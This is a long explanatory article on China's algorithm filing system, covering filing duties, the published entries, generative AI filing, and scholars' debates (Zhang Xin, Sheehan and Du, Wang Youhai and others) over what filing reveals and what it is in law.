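# Zhang Xin on China's algorithm filing system

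## What companies must file and what the public can see

Under China's algorithm filing system (算法备案, also translated as algorithm registration), certain online services must submit prescribed information about their algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC runs an online algorithm registry and publishes part of what it receives. The legal basis is the Provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*), which the CAC issued in 2021 jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator. They took effect on 1 March 2022 and are referred to here as "the 2022 Provisions". Zhang Xin (张欣), a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing who writes on algorithmic accountability, has analysed filing as a way for the regulator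 to obtain information. How well it can serve that purpose depends first on what companies must submit.

### Who must file, and by when

"Algorithmic recommendation" has a wide meaning here. Article 2 names five types of algorithm, and the first list of filings that the CAC released, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has examples of each:

- generation and synthesis, such as the tool in the video app Kuaishou that restyles users' photos and clips;
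- personalised push, such as the feed of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok;
- ranking and selection, such as the trending list on the social network Weibo;
- search and filtering, such as the 360 search engine;
- dispatch and decision-making, such as the system that matches Meituan's food orders to couriers.

Article 24 requires companies using these algorithms to file only if they provide services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", in the English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The 2022 Provisions do not define the phrase. The law firm Linklaters expected it to cover mostly news and other content services, but then found that the first list included algorithms that recommend jobs and consumer goods, arrange food deliveries and turn speech into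 text. Its lawyers could not tell whether companies were eager to look compliant or provincial offices of the CAC were interpreting the phrase broadly. A guide that the Guangzhou city government has put online, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, suggests a broad interpretation. Its main text tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services in China to file, and the narrower wording of Article 24 appears only in a marginal comment.

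A provider must file within 10 working days of launching its service, report any change in the filed information within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of shutting the service down. Article 24 requires it to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, the content it proposes to make public, and "other such information". If the documents are complete, the national or provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If something is missing, the office must refuse the filing and explain why within the same period. Completeness is the only criterion in the article, although Liu (刘, 2025) notes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that lawyers dispute the legal nature of filing. Once the filing is accepted, the provider must display the number prominently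 on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

Where no other law sets a punishment, a company that fails to file faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to its content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. A company that obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material loses the filing and receives a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, it also faces the same suspension and fine. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but the suspension is a real problem for a news or video app because it cannot post anything new.

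### The steps of a filing

The Guangzhou guide divides the procedure into two stages. The company first files information about itself. It can file an algorithm only after officials approve this information. For the algorithm filing, it submits four documents along with the algorithm's basic data and information about the product that uses it. A firm that supplies technology to others gives the form of its technical service instead of the product information.

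The first is a commitment letter (算法备案承诺书). The second is a statement on how the company carries out its "primary responsibility for algorithm security". Article 7 of the 2022 Provisions sets out what this involves. Providers must have systems for reviewing how their algorithms work, conducting ethics reviews, checking what users publish, protecting data and responding to incidents, and must employ specialised staff in proportion to the size of the service.

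The third of the four, the security self-assessment, is potentially the most informative. The company writes it about its own algorithm. It differs from the security assessment that Article 27 requires under other state rules and from the assessments that the authorities carry out under Article 28. Outsiders cannot easily establish what a good self-assessment must contain. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, studied the registry's user manual for *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) and concluded that these reports "could be anything from cursory to comprehensive". The reports could deal mainly with illegal content, or also with misuse of generative models and attacks on the algorithm.

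The last item in the filing is the text that the company proposes for publication, so the public reads the company's own description of its algorithm rather than a summary by the regulator.

The company submits these documents with a long form. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese affairs, goes through the manual field by field. Much of the form covers ordinary company data, including the number of monthly active users, whether users must register under their real names, and whether the product had prior government approval. The company then enters the algorithm's name, version number and launch date, writes a description of up to 200 characters, and picks an application scenario from a drop-down menu. It uploads the self-assessment and the text for publication as files of up to 20 megabytes each.

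### What stays with the regulator

The more sensitive fields come under "detailed attributes". They cover whether the input includes biometric data, whether it includes identity information, and the name of each open-source or self-built dataset behind the model. Sheehan and Du describe naming the datasets and their sources as a requirement, but according to Pekingnology, the whole part on training data is optional and a company can leave it blank. Both readings of the manual relied on screenshots of the same form, so it is safe to conclude only that the form gives the CAC a place to collect this information, not that the CAC holds it for every algorithm. The manual also shows two further headings, on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and safeguards, but not their pages, so nobody outside the process can tell from it what companies enter there.

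Companies do not appear to have to file their source code. When the first list came out in August 2022, news reports said tech giants had handed their algorithms to the government, and some observers took the filing requirement to mean direct access to the code. Sheehan and Du found nothing in the manual to support this, and further reporting agreed with them. However, Article 28 requires providers to give the authorities the technical and data support they need during an inspection, so a filing that raises questions could lead to demands for much more than the filing contains. Article 29 requires the people who take part in such assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

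### What the public sees

A public entry is usually a single page with six short answers, which mainly describe the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, application scenario and purpose. Companies also post such descriptions on their own sites, because Article 16 separately requires them to tell users in outline how their recommendations work.

Some entries give less detail than others. The video site Youku (优酷) explains that its search combines a text index with neural-network matching, which can find relevant videos even when their titles don't contain the words in the query, and that it then deliberately mixes the results so that one kind of content does not crowd out the rest. Youku also says its personalised recommendations draw on sex, age, region, and viewing and search history. Douyin's entry, which Pekingnology translates, describes an "interest exploration" mechanism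 that includes some categories the user seldom watches and one piece of random content in each round of recommendations. Users learn something from this, but the entry gives no figure for how much unfamiliar content is included and doesn't state how much a like counts relative to a share or a finished video.

Weibo's "hot search" list, the ranking of trending topics that millions of Chinese users check for news, shows how little a formula can reveal. Sheehan and Du report that the entry describes the algorithm as a sum of three kinds of popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient":

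score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction coefficient

Weibo's entry gives a formula for ranking topics but discloses neither the coefficients nor how Weibo calculates them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that topic A scores 60 for search, 50 for discussion and 40 for dissemination, a sum of 150, while topic B scores 50, 40 and 30, a sum of 120. Each sum is multiplied by the topic's coefficient, so B ranks above A whenever its coefficient is more than 1.25 times A's. Someone who knew all three popularity figures for both topics still could not work out their order. The formula also doesn't specify the period over which Weibo counts searches, or how it puts searches and reposts on a common scale. Sheehan and Du remark that an observer who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

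Article 11 requires providers to maintain mechanisms for manual intervention and to present content in line with "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, including hot-search lists. The formula also has no term for this. Tencent's entry for its news ranking on the August 2022 list does mention "intervention strategies" (干预策略) but does not explain them.

### From recommendation feeds to generative AI

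That first list contained 30 algorithms from 24 companies. By Linklaters' count, the algorithms ran in 37 apps, 11 websites and four mini programs (small applications that open inside a larger app). Seventeen of the 30 were personalised-push algorithms and only two generated or synthesised content. Further batches followed, including one of 39 algorithms on 1 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

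By then, the filing duty had already expanded under rules that took effect in January 2023. These cover deep synthesis, meaning the artificial production of text, speech, music, images and virtual characters. Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任, 周; 2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the rules extend algorithm filing to the "technical supporters" behind a service as well as its provider, subject to the same test of public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability. A company that supplies a voice generator to other people's apps may therefore have to file even if it has no audience of its own.

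The interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. They require generative services that meet the same test to undergo a security assessment and complete algorithm filing under the 2022 Provisions. There is now a second procedure, generative AI service filing, which people in the industry often call large-model filing. The names are easy to confuse, and one chatbot can fall under both procedures. The comparison below follows Article 25 and the Guangzhou guide.

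| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An algorithm, with the product or technical service that uses it | A generative AI service for the public |
| Route | Online filing system | Provincial office first, then the national CAC |
| Main documents | Commitment letter, responsibility statement, security self-assessment, text for publication | Filing form, security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions |
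| Access to the working system | Not among the listed documents | Test accounts and details of the programming interface |
| Official check | Completeness of the documents | Document review and technical testing, at both levels |

The largest practical difference is that a company seeking generative AI service filing must supply test accounts both with and without its additional moderation rules, so that officials can compare what the model produces on its own with what users would see. If the provincial office finds problems, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If the filing fails the national review, the company has to start over. Officials also have more definite criteria, because in February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements covering training data, the model and safety measures. The requirements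 are not binding, but Jia (贾), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, describes them as the first time a national body had set out the substance of an algorithm security assessment.

Registration (登记) is a lighter procedure for applications that call an already filed model, for instance through its programming interface. The local CAC office handles it, and the developer does not have to submit a security assessment report.

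The latest official figures are for generative AI and come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 applications or functions had been registered. The CAC added 133 of these filings and 224 of the registrations in September and October. These figures count services and applications, so they don't show how many algorithms are in the registry.

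On 9 November 2026, a combined system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services replaced the old algorithm filing system, according to the CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The 2022 manual therefore describes a form that companies no longer use, and individual fields may have changed. The notice gives no total for filed algorithms and announces no change to who must file or to the items in Article 24.

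A larger revision is under way to the general rules on internet information services, which the 2022 Provisions cite among their legal bases. The CAC published a new draft on 3 July 2026, with *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), and took comments until 2 August. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft would expand the rules from 27 articles to 94 and bring two decades of separate platform rules into one framework.

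## Zhang Xin's analysis of filing as a source of information for regulators

Zhang Xin was an associate professor when *China Daily* published an interview with Zhang in January 2024. Zhang studies algorithmic impact assessment and the governance of generative AI. This account of Zhang's views draws on that interview and a 2021 paper, *算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案*. The paper came out before the registry existed and the interview was about AI governance more broadly, so neither shows which weaknesses Zhang sees in filing or how Zhang would correct them. They are still relevant to the broader question of what a regulator needs to know about an algorithm and who should supply that information.

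### Filing as information regulation

Information regulation (信息规制) requires firms to produce or disclose information, without directly prescribing their conduct. Wang Youhai (王由海, 2023), a doctoral researcher at China University of Political Science and Law, applies the idea to administrative filing in general in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*. According to Wang, a filing duty requires whoever carries out an activity to take a positive step, without prohibiting the activity, and this gives the authorities information they can use for supervision.

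An official can see which topics are trending on Weibo, but not why one topic ranks above another or whether the company has considered what happens when the ranking goes wrong. The company knows much more about both. Filing gives the CAC some of that knowledge through the algorithm's basic data and the company's self-assessment.

Filing lets the CAC find the responsible company without first having to investigate who runs the service. It also helps the CAC decide where to look more closely, since the 2022 Provisions call for stricter or lighter management according to factors such as the number of users, and the old filing form asked for monthly active users. Filing also provides a modest form of accountability, because it puts the company's statements on record, and a company that misled the CAC can later lose its filing.

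The regulator has endorsed a similar view of the system. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published in March 2022, says filing serves to collect information, make information public and encourage companies to govern themselves. It does not explain how filing encourages self-governance, but it most likely does so through the security self-assessment, because a company that has to describe its algorithm's risks has a reason to examine them first. The commentary calls this "flexible governance" and says the filing system still needs refinement.

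All of this depends on the quality of what the company writes, which the completeness check in Article 25 does not test.

### Zhang's case for impact assessment

Zhang's 2021 paper is about algorithmic impact assessment, a more demanding instrument than filing. An assessment is a structured evaluation of an algorithm's likely effects on people and society, and its result determines what duties follow. Zhang argues for reasonable transparency and for trust in algorithms, compares the United States with Canada, and proposes a design for China that combines internal and external assessment.

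Operators can provide this kind of transparency without publishing source code. An assessment can state what an automated system decides, whom it might harm and what the operator has done about those harms. Someone refused a benefit by the system would learn more from that statement than from thousands of lines of code.

Canada and the United States were at different stages when Zhang wrote. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they start using an automated decision system. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with heavier duties at higher levels. From the second level up, departments must have qualified experts review the system, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results.

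The United States had no equivalent federal duty for companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in 2019 but not passed, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies and data brokers to assess their high-risk automated systems. These businesses would have had to consult outside auditors and technical experts where reasonably possible, but could have decided for themselves whether to publish the assessments.

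Combining internal and external assessment helps make up for the weaknesses of each. A company's engineers know the system and can change it before launch, but they have an interest in a favourable result. Outsiders are better placed to challenge that result if the company gives them enough access to test it.

Algorithm filing includes only the internal half of Zhang's design. A filing can be accepted without an outside assessment, and the 2022 Provisions do not require an official inspection for every filing. Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the self-assessment does not produce a score that automatically triggers further duties. This comparison applies Zhang's theory to a system that came later, and the 2021 paper does not itself make this criticism.

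### Generative AI and the value chain

In the interview (Yang and Liu 2024, in *AI revolution*), Zhang argued that a governance framework should fit the AI industry's value chain. One company may train a model, another may build an application on it, and a third may offer that application to customers.

Zhang's point is general, but it matters for filing because these companies know different things. A model's developer knows how it was trained but may know nothing about what a particular app does with it, while the app's operator knows its users and their complaints but perhaps nothing about the training data. A regulator that asked only the operator would miss what the developer knows, and asking every company for everything would produce many blank or speculative answers. China's rules already divide the reporting to some extent, through the filing duty for technical supporters and the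 lighter registration for applications that call a filed model.

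## Where other analysts agree and disagree

### Does filing inform the regulator?

Dividing the reporting between developers and operators only helps if officials can use what they receive. Sheehan and Du made the best case for the registry in 2022, although they considered the published entries almost meaningless. They argued that before the registry, Chinese officials did not know which questions they were failing to ask. In their view, even basic information about the country's influential algorithms could show the CAC what it was missing and give it a basis for demanding more. They compared this with the government's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy and which many people called futile. Officials gradually learned how the industry worked and tightened the rules until they had what they wanted.

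The main evidence on the other side is a meeting between the CAC and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" and that ByteDance's staff had to resort to metaphors. This was a single meeting, held in 2022 or earlier, and engineers use metaphors with most audiences. But if it was typical, asking companies for more information would achieve little, because an official who struggles with a simplified account of a recommendation model would not learn much from a list of its training datasets. Better staff would not solve everything either, since even developers cannot easily explain the decisions of deep-learning systems, as Sheehan and Du point out.

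Both accounts can be right, because the CAC can learn from filings which companies run which kinds of algorithm without being able to judge whether a company's description is accurate.

More has since come out about what the CAC asks for. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found seven official templates for the security self-assessment, each for a different category of algorithm. All seven require companies to cover risk mitigation and users' rights. The other required topics vary:

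| Template | Further required topics |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation; information retrieval; ranking and selection | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Scheduling and dispatch | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI, technical support | Model security, data security |
| Generative AI, service to users | Content governance, model security, data security |

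The templates require a food-delivery company to evaluate the decisions its dispatch system makes, and a news app to explain how it keeps its recommendations varied. These distinctions are sensible, and they fit Sheehan and Du's prediction that the CAC would build on a limited start. But they don't prove that officials learned from the filings. The CAC relies heavily on outside lawyers and engineers when it drafts rules, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, according to Sheehan. These advisers could have suggested the templates without reading a filing.

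Pi and colleagues are uncertain whether the CAC has the capacity to check the self-assessments that organisations file. They could not observe how officials verify these documents or whether there are enough staff to do so. By November 2025 there were 5,822 entries, nearly 200 times as many as on the first list, from 3,787 companies and other organisations, and each entry should have a self-assessment.

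The registry is more useful as a census, since it can show officials where the industry is growing and who has joined it, even if every entry is vague. Generative AI services make up 67.3% of the entries and technical support for generative AI another 20%, which leaves roughly 740 algorithms of all other kinds. About three-quarters of the organisations have filed only one algorithm. The five most frequent filers (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) together account for 105 entries, less than 2% of the total.

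The filing lists also have limits as a census. The AI company DeepSeek first appeared in a list of June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Liu Tianlong counted 940 products on the deep synthesis lists as of that April, and nothing in DeepSeek's entry showed that it would matter more than the rest. Local subsidies may also inflate some cities' filing counts. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

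Zhang has not assessed what the CAC learns from filing, but the outside assessment in the 2021 proposal would let a regulator rely less on the company's own account.

### Does filing inform the public?

The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan could find came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money.

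The published entries do not meet that standard. A company that sold places in its search results could still publish an accurate account of how its software matches words. But some entries contain facts that matter to people outside the company. Couriers had complained for years about impossible deadlines, and Meituan states in its filing that its system calculates four delivery times for an order and gives the courier the longest. Couriers cannot check this from the filing, though, and Sheehan notes anecdotal evidence that their working conditions remain gruelling.

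Pi and colleagues compared China's register with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to see what a register can offer the public. Under the UK standard, public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The researchers read both countries' official rules, guidance and templates and compared aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and arrangements for publication and updating. They then analysed the published entries. They chose not to measure whether either register works, so their results describe how each is designed and what it contains.

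China's system covers companies, publishes little, and blocks or punishes those that do not comply. The British system covers government, publishes both the short summary and the detailed record by default, and has no outside review or penalties. The detailed record covers a tool's data and model, human review, ways to appeal, and risks. The UK had only about eighty records by 2025, but readers can search them by organisation, function or stage of deployment.

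Pi and colleagues found no comparable way to search or filter the Chinese entries, which the CAC releases in batches as Word documents, but Liu Tianlong writes that the public can look up filed algorithms online. Both may be right if the system let people find an algorithm they already knew about but not explore the whole collection. Both describe the system that the CAC replaced in November 2026.

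The British records also show that a longer form is not enough. In 2022, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published a record for a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. They described the data, listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the record, and readers had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold. China formally addresses this problem with a deadline of 10 working days for reporting changes. The British register has still been of some use to critics. Amnesty International UK drew on it for an investigation of automated policing.

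Sheehan and Du see the Chinese registry's design as a political choice. They compare the registry with model cards, short documents in which some AI developers report how well a model performs, often for different demographic groups. Model cards are written for both experts and laypeople and can help them look for bias. In China, the government and the public receive different versions of a filing, and the government keeps the job of deciding what counts as a risk.

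Liu Tianlong thinks the system is weak because companies decide what to publish. Liu wants the authorities to set disclosure duties according to risk, list what companies may keep secret, and open a channel for public complaints. These ideas are reasonable, but Liu also suggests letting companies use algorithms they developed themselves without disclosing or filing them, as long as the algorithms are explainable. Large platforms usually build their own recommendation systems, so this exemption could cover the algorithms that most people want to know about.

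Zhang, who argued for reasonable transparency in 2021, has not assessed the registry's public entries.

### The platform disclosures of 2025

In 2025 several platforms explained far more about their algorithms than they had in the registry. Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January and opened a website about its algorithm in March, according to Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*. The site later added an interactive demonstration that lets visitors follow a video through the stages of recommendation and increase the random variation to see the feed become more diverse.

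Some of this was new even to people who follow the industry. In *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, Wang Xiaowei (王小伟, 2025) of *Securities Times* reports that a Douyin engineer said the platform hardly uses labels, contrary to the common belief that it labels videos and users and then matches them. Neural networks estimate how likely each user is to take actions such as liking a video or watching it to the end, and Douyin recommends the videos with the highest estimates. Meituan published its rules for allocating orders and promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year. Weibo added short explanations to topics on its trending list.

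The timing suggests that filing did not cause this, since the duty to file had existed for almost three years. The change was in enforcement. On 24 November 2024 the CAC announced a campaign against abuses of algorithms that would run until 14 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*. Its targets included manipulated rankings, algorithms that harm gig workers, and prices that vary with a customer's profile. The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* also lists repetitive recommendations. Chinese commentators call the result an "information cocoon" (信息茧房), in which users see more and more of the same content.

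The campaign came with a checklist, which Cai Ming (蔡明) of the law firm Guantao explains in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Platforms had to publish the principle and main factors behind their trending lists, with examples. They also had to keep logs of each topic's position and the data used to calculate its popularity, for inspection. This information is much closer to what someone would need to test Weibo's ranking than the formula in its 2022 entry. Sheehan and Du had predicted this kind of follow-up demand, although years of public complaints about trending lists could have prompted it just as well as the filings.

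Later events also point to enforcement. On 30 March 2025 a bureau of the central internet regulator hosted a session, which Douyin helped to organise, on steering algorithms towards "mainstream values". The report *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou [李政葳, 雷渺鑫, 周仕兴], 2025) describes a scheme that Weibo had run with media outlets since 2024 to get more "positive energy" topics onto its trending list. In May, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) described changes at Douyin, the social shopping app Xiaohongshu and other platforms as a response to the regulator's clampdown.

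In August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). That wording closely follows the duty to inform users in Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions, rather than the filing duty in Article 24.

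Filing did play a part in the process. Cai advises companies to describe their measures against information cocoons in both the self-assessment and the text for publication, with flowcharts or pseudocode if necessary. A company that took this advice would have improved its filing because of the campaign. Commercial pressure also mattered. One person interviewed by *Securities Times* linked Meituan's gentler treatment of couriers to the entry of JD.com, a strong competitor, into food delivery.

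Some observers told *Securities Times* that certain platforms were merely using the new disclosures to advertise themselves, announcing improvements without revealing their core rules or offering third-party evidence. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports that the CAC said in May that the campaign had achieved some results but that problems persisted, including poor-quality recommendations.

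### Is filing a record or a permission?

Chinese authorities use the word *beian* (备案, filing) for procedures that have little in common. Wang Youhai sorts them by when a filing takes place and how closely the authority examines it:

| | Authority checks only the form | Authority examines the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the activity begins | Preventive filing (预防型备案) | Licensing-type filing (许可型备案) |
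| After the activity begins | Notification filing (告知型备案) | Meta-regulatory filing (后设型备案) |

Under preventive filing, for example, makers of the lowest class of diagnostic test reagents must file a product before they produce it. Under notification filing, the authority lets the activity start and relies on later inspections. Meta-regulatory filing also lets people begin first, but the authority then examines whether they are suitable. For example, a financial holding company must file a director's appointment within five days of making it. Wang accepts only these three types as true filings. The licensing type is a licence under another name, and Wang wants the state to abolish it or convert it into a proper licence.

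Wang does not discuss algorithms. Going by the text of the 2022 Provisions, algorithm filing is notification filing, because companies file after launch and officials check only that the filing is complete. Wang would still object to its legal basis, because the 2022 Provisions are departmental rules, and Wang thinks even a notification duty needs a higher-level law or regulation.

Liu Tianlong writes about algorithms specifically and disagrees with Wang about what filing is in law. Liu reviews four theories: that filing is a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a "factual act" (事实行为), meaning something an authority does without intending to change anyone's rights or duties. Liu chooses the last, arguing that officials only collect and archive information and examine only its form. Wang rejects this view for filing in general. He argues that a filing rule binds the company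 to report and to keep meeting the requirements, so filing has legal effects, even though it does not yet fit any established category of administrative act.

The dispute matters most to a company whose filing the authorities refuse or ignore. Wang concludes that such a company should be able to seek administrative review or go to court. Liu does not discuss remedies, but a company would find it harder to challenge an act that supposedly does not affect its rights.

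Wang has the better argument, partly because Liu does not stick to the idea that filing is a mere archive. Liu rejects the licence theory because an entry barrier would hold back technology, but then calls for strict review and firm approval in advance. Liu cites Articles 24 and 25 in support, although Article 24 lets a company file after launch. Requiring review and approval in advance would turn filing into the disguised licence that Wang wants to get rid of.

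*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article on filing for generative AI, makes more modest proposals. It recommends confirming that the authorities have a duty to receive documents and review the procedure, specifying what they must tell a company whose documents need correction, and setting review standards for different classes of algorithm. After filing, officials would use remote checks and random inspections, and supervise companies according to their compliance record. The CAC would learn little more about an algorithm from these changes, but a company would know what was missing from its documents and who had to act next.

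Zhang takes no position on the legal nature of filing in either the 2021 paper or the 2024 interview.

The generative AI measures of July 2023 did not explicitly change the filing procedure, but Sheehan found that regulators began to run it more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Article 25 provides for a check that filings are complete, but does not give regulators discretion to withhold acceptance over safety.

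At first, companies and officials worked out informally what counted as "safe enough". In October 2023 a standards body published a draft with numerical tests. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse sensitive questions, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse them all.

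These figures may not be the current pass marks. Non-binding requirements followed in February 2024, and Jia observed that it was still unclear how their results ("meets", "does not meet" or "not applicable") would connect to algorithm filing. A 2025 national standard covers audits of training data, monitoring of outputs and risk management after launch. Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. They also found no explicit legal basis for the consultation and testing with local CAC offices. Under Wang's scheme, a filing that officials review in this way counts as a licence.

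Ordinary algorithm filing is harder to classify. Pi and colleagues describe its review as a procedural check, which fits Article 25. But they also say it is illegal to deploy an algorithm without a filing number, and Cai tells companies that the regulator must review their security documents before launch. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Article 24, which allows developers to file after launch. App stores may explain part of the difference. On regulators' instructions, some now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app, so a developer who planned to file after launch might be unable to launch.
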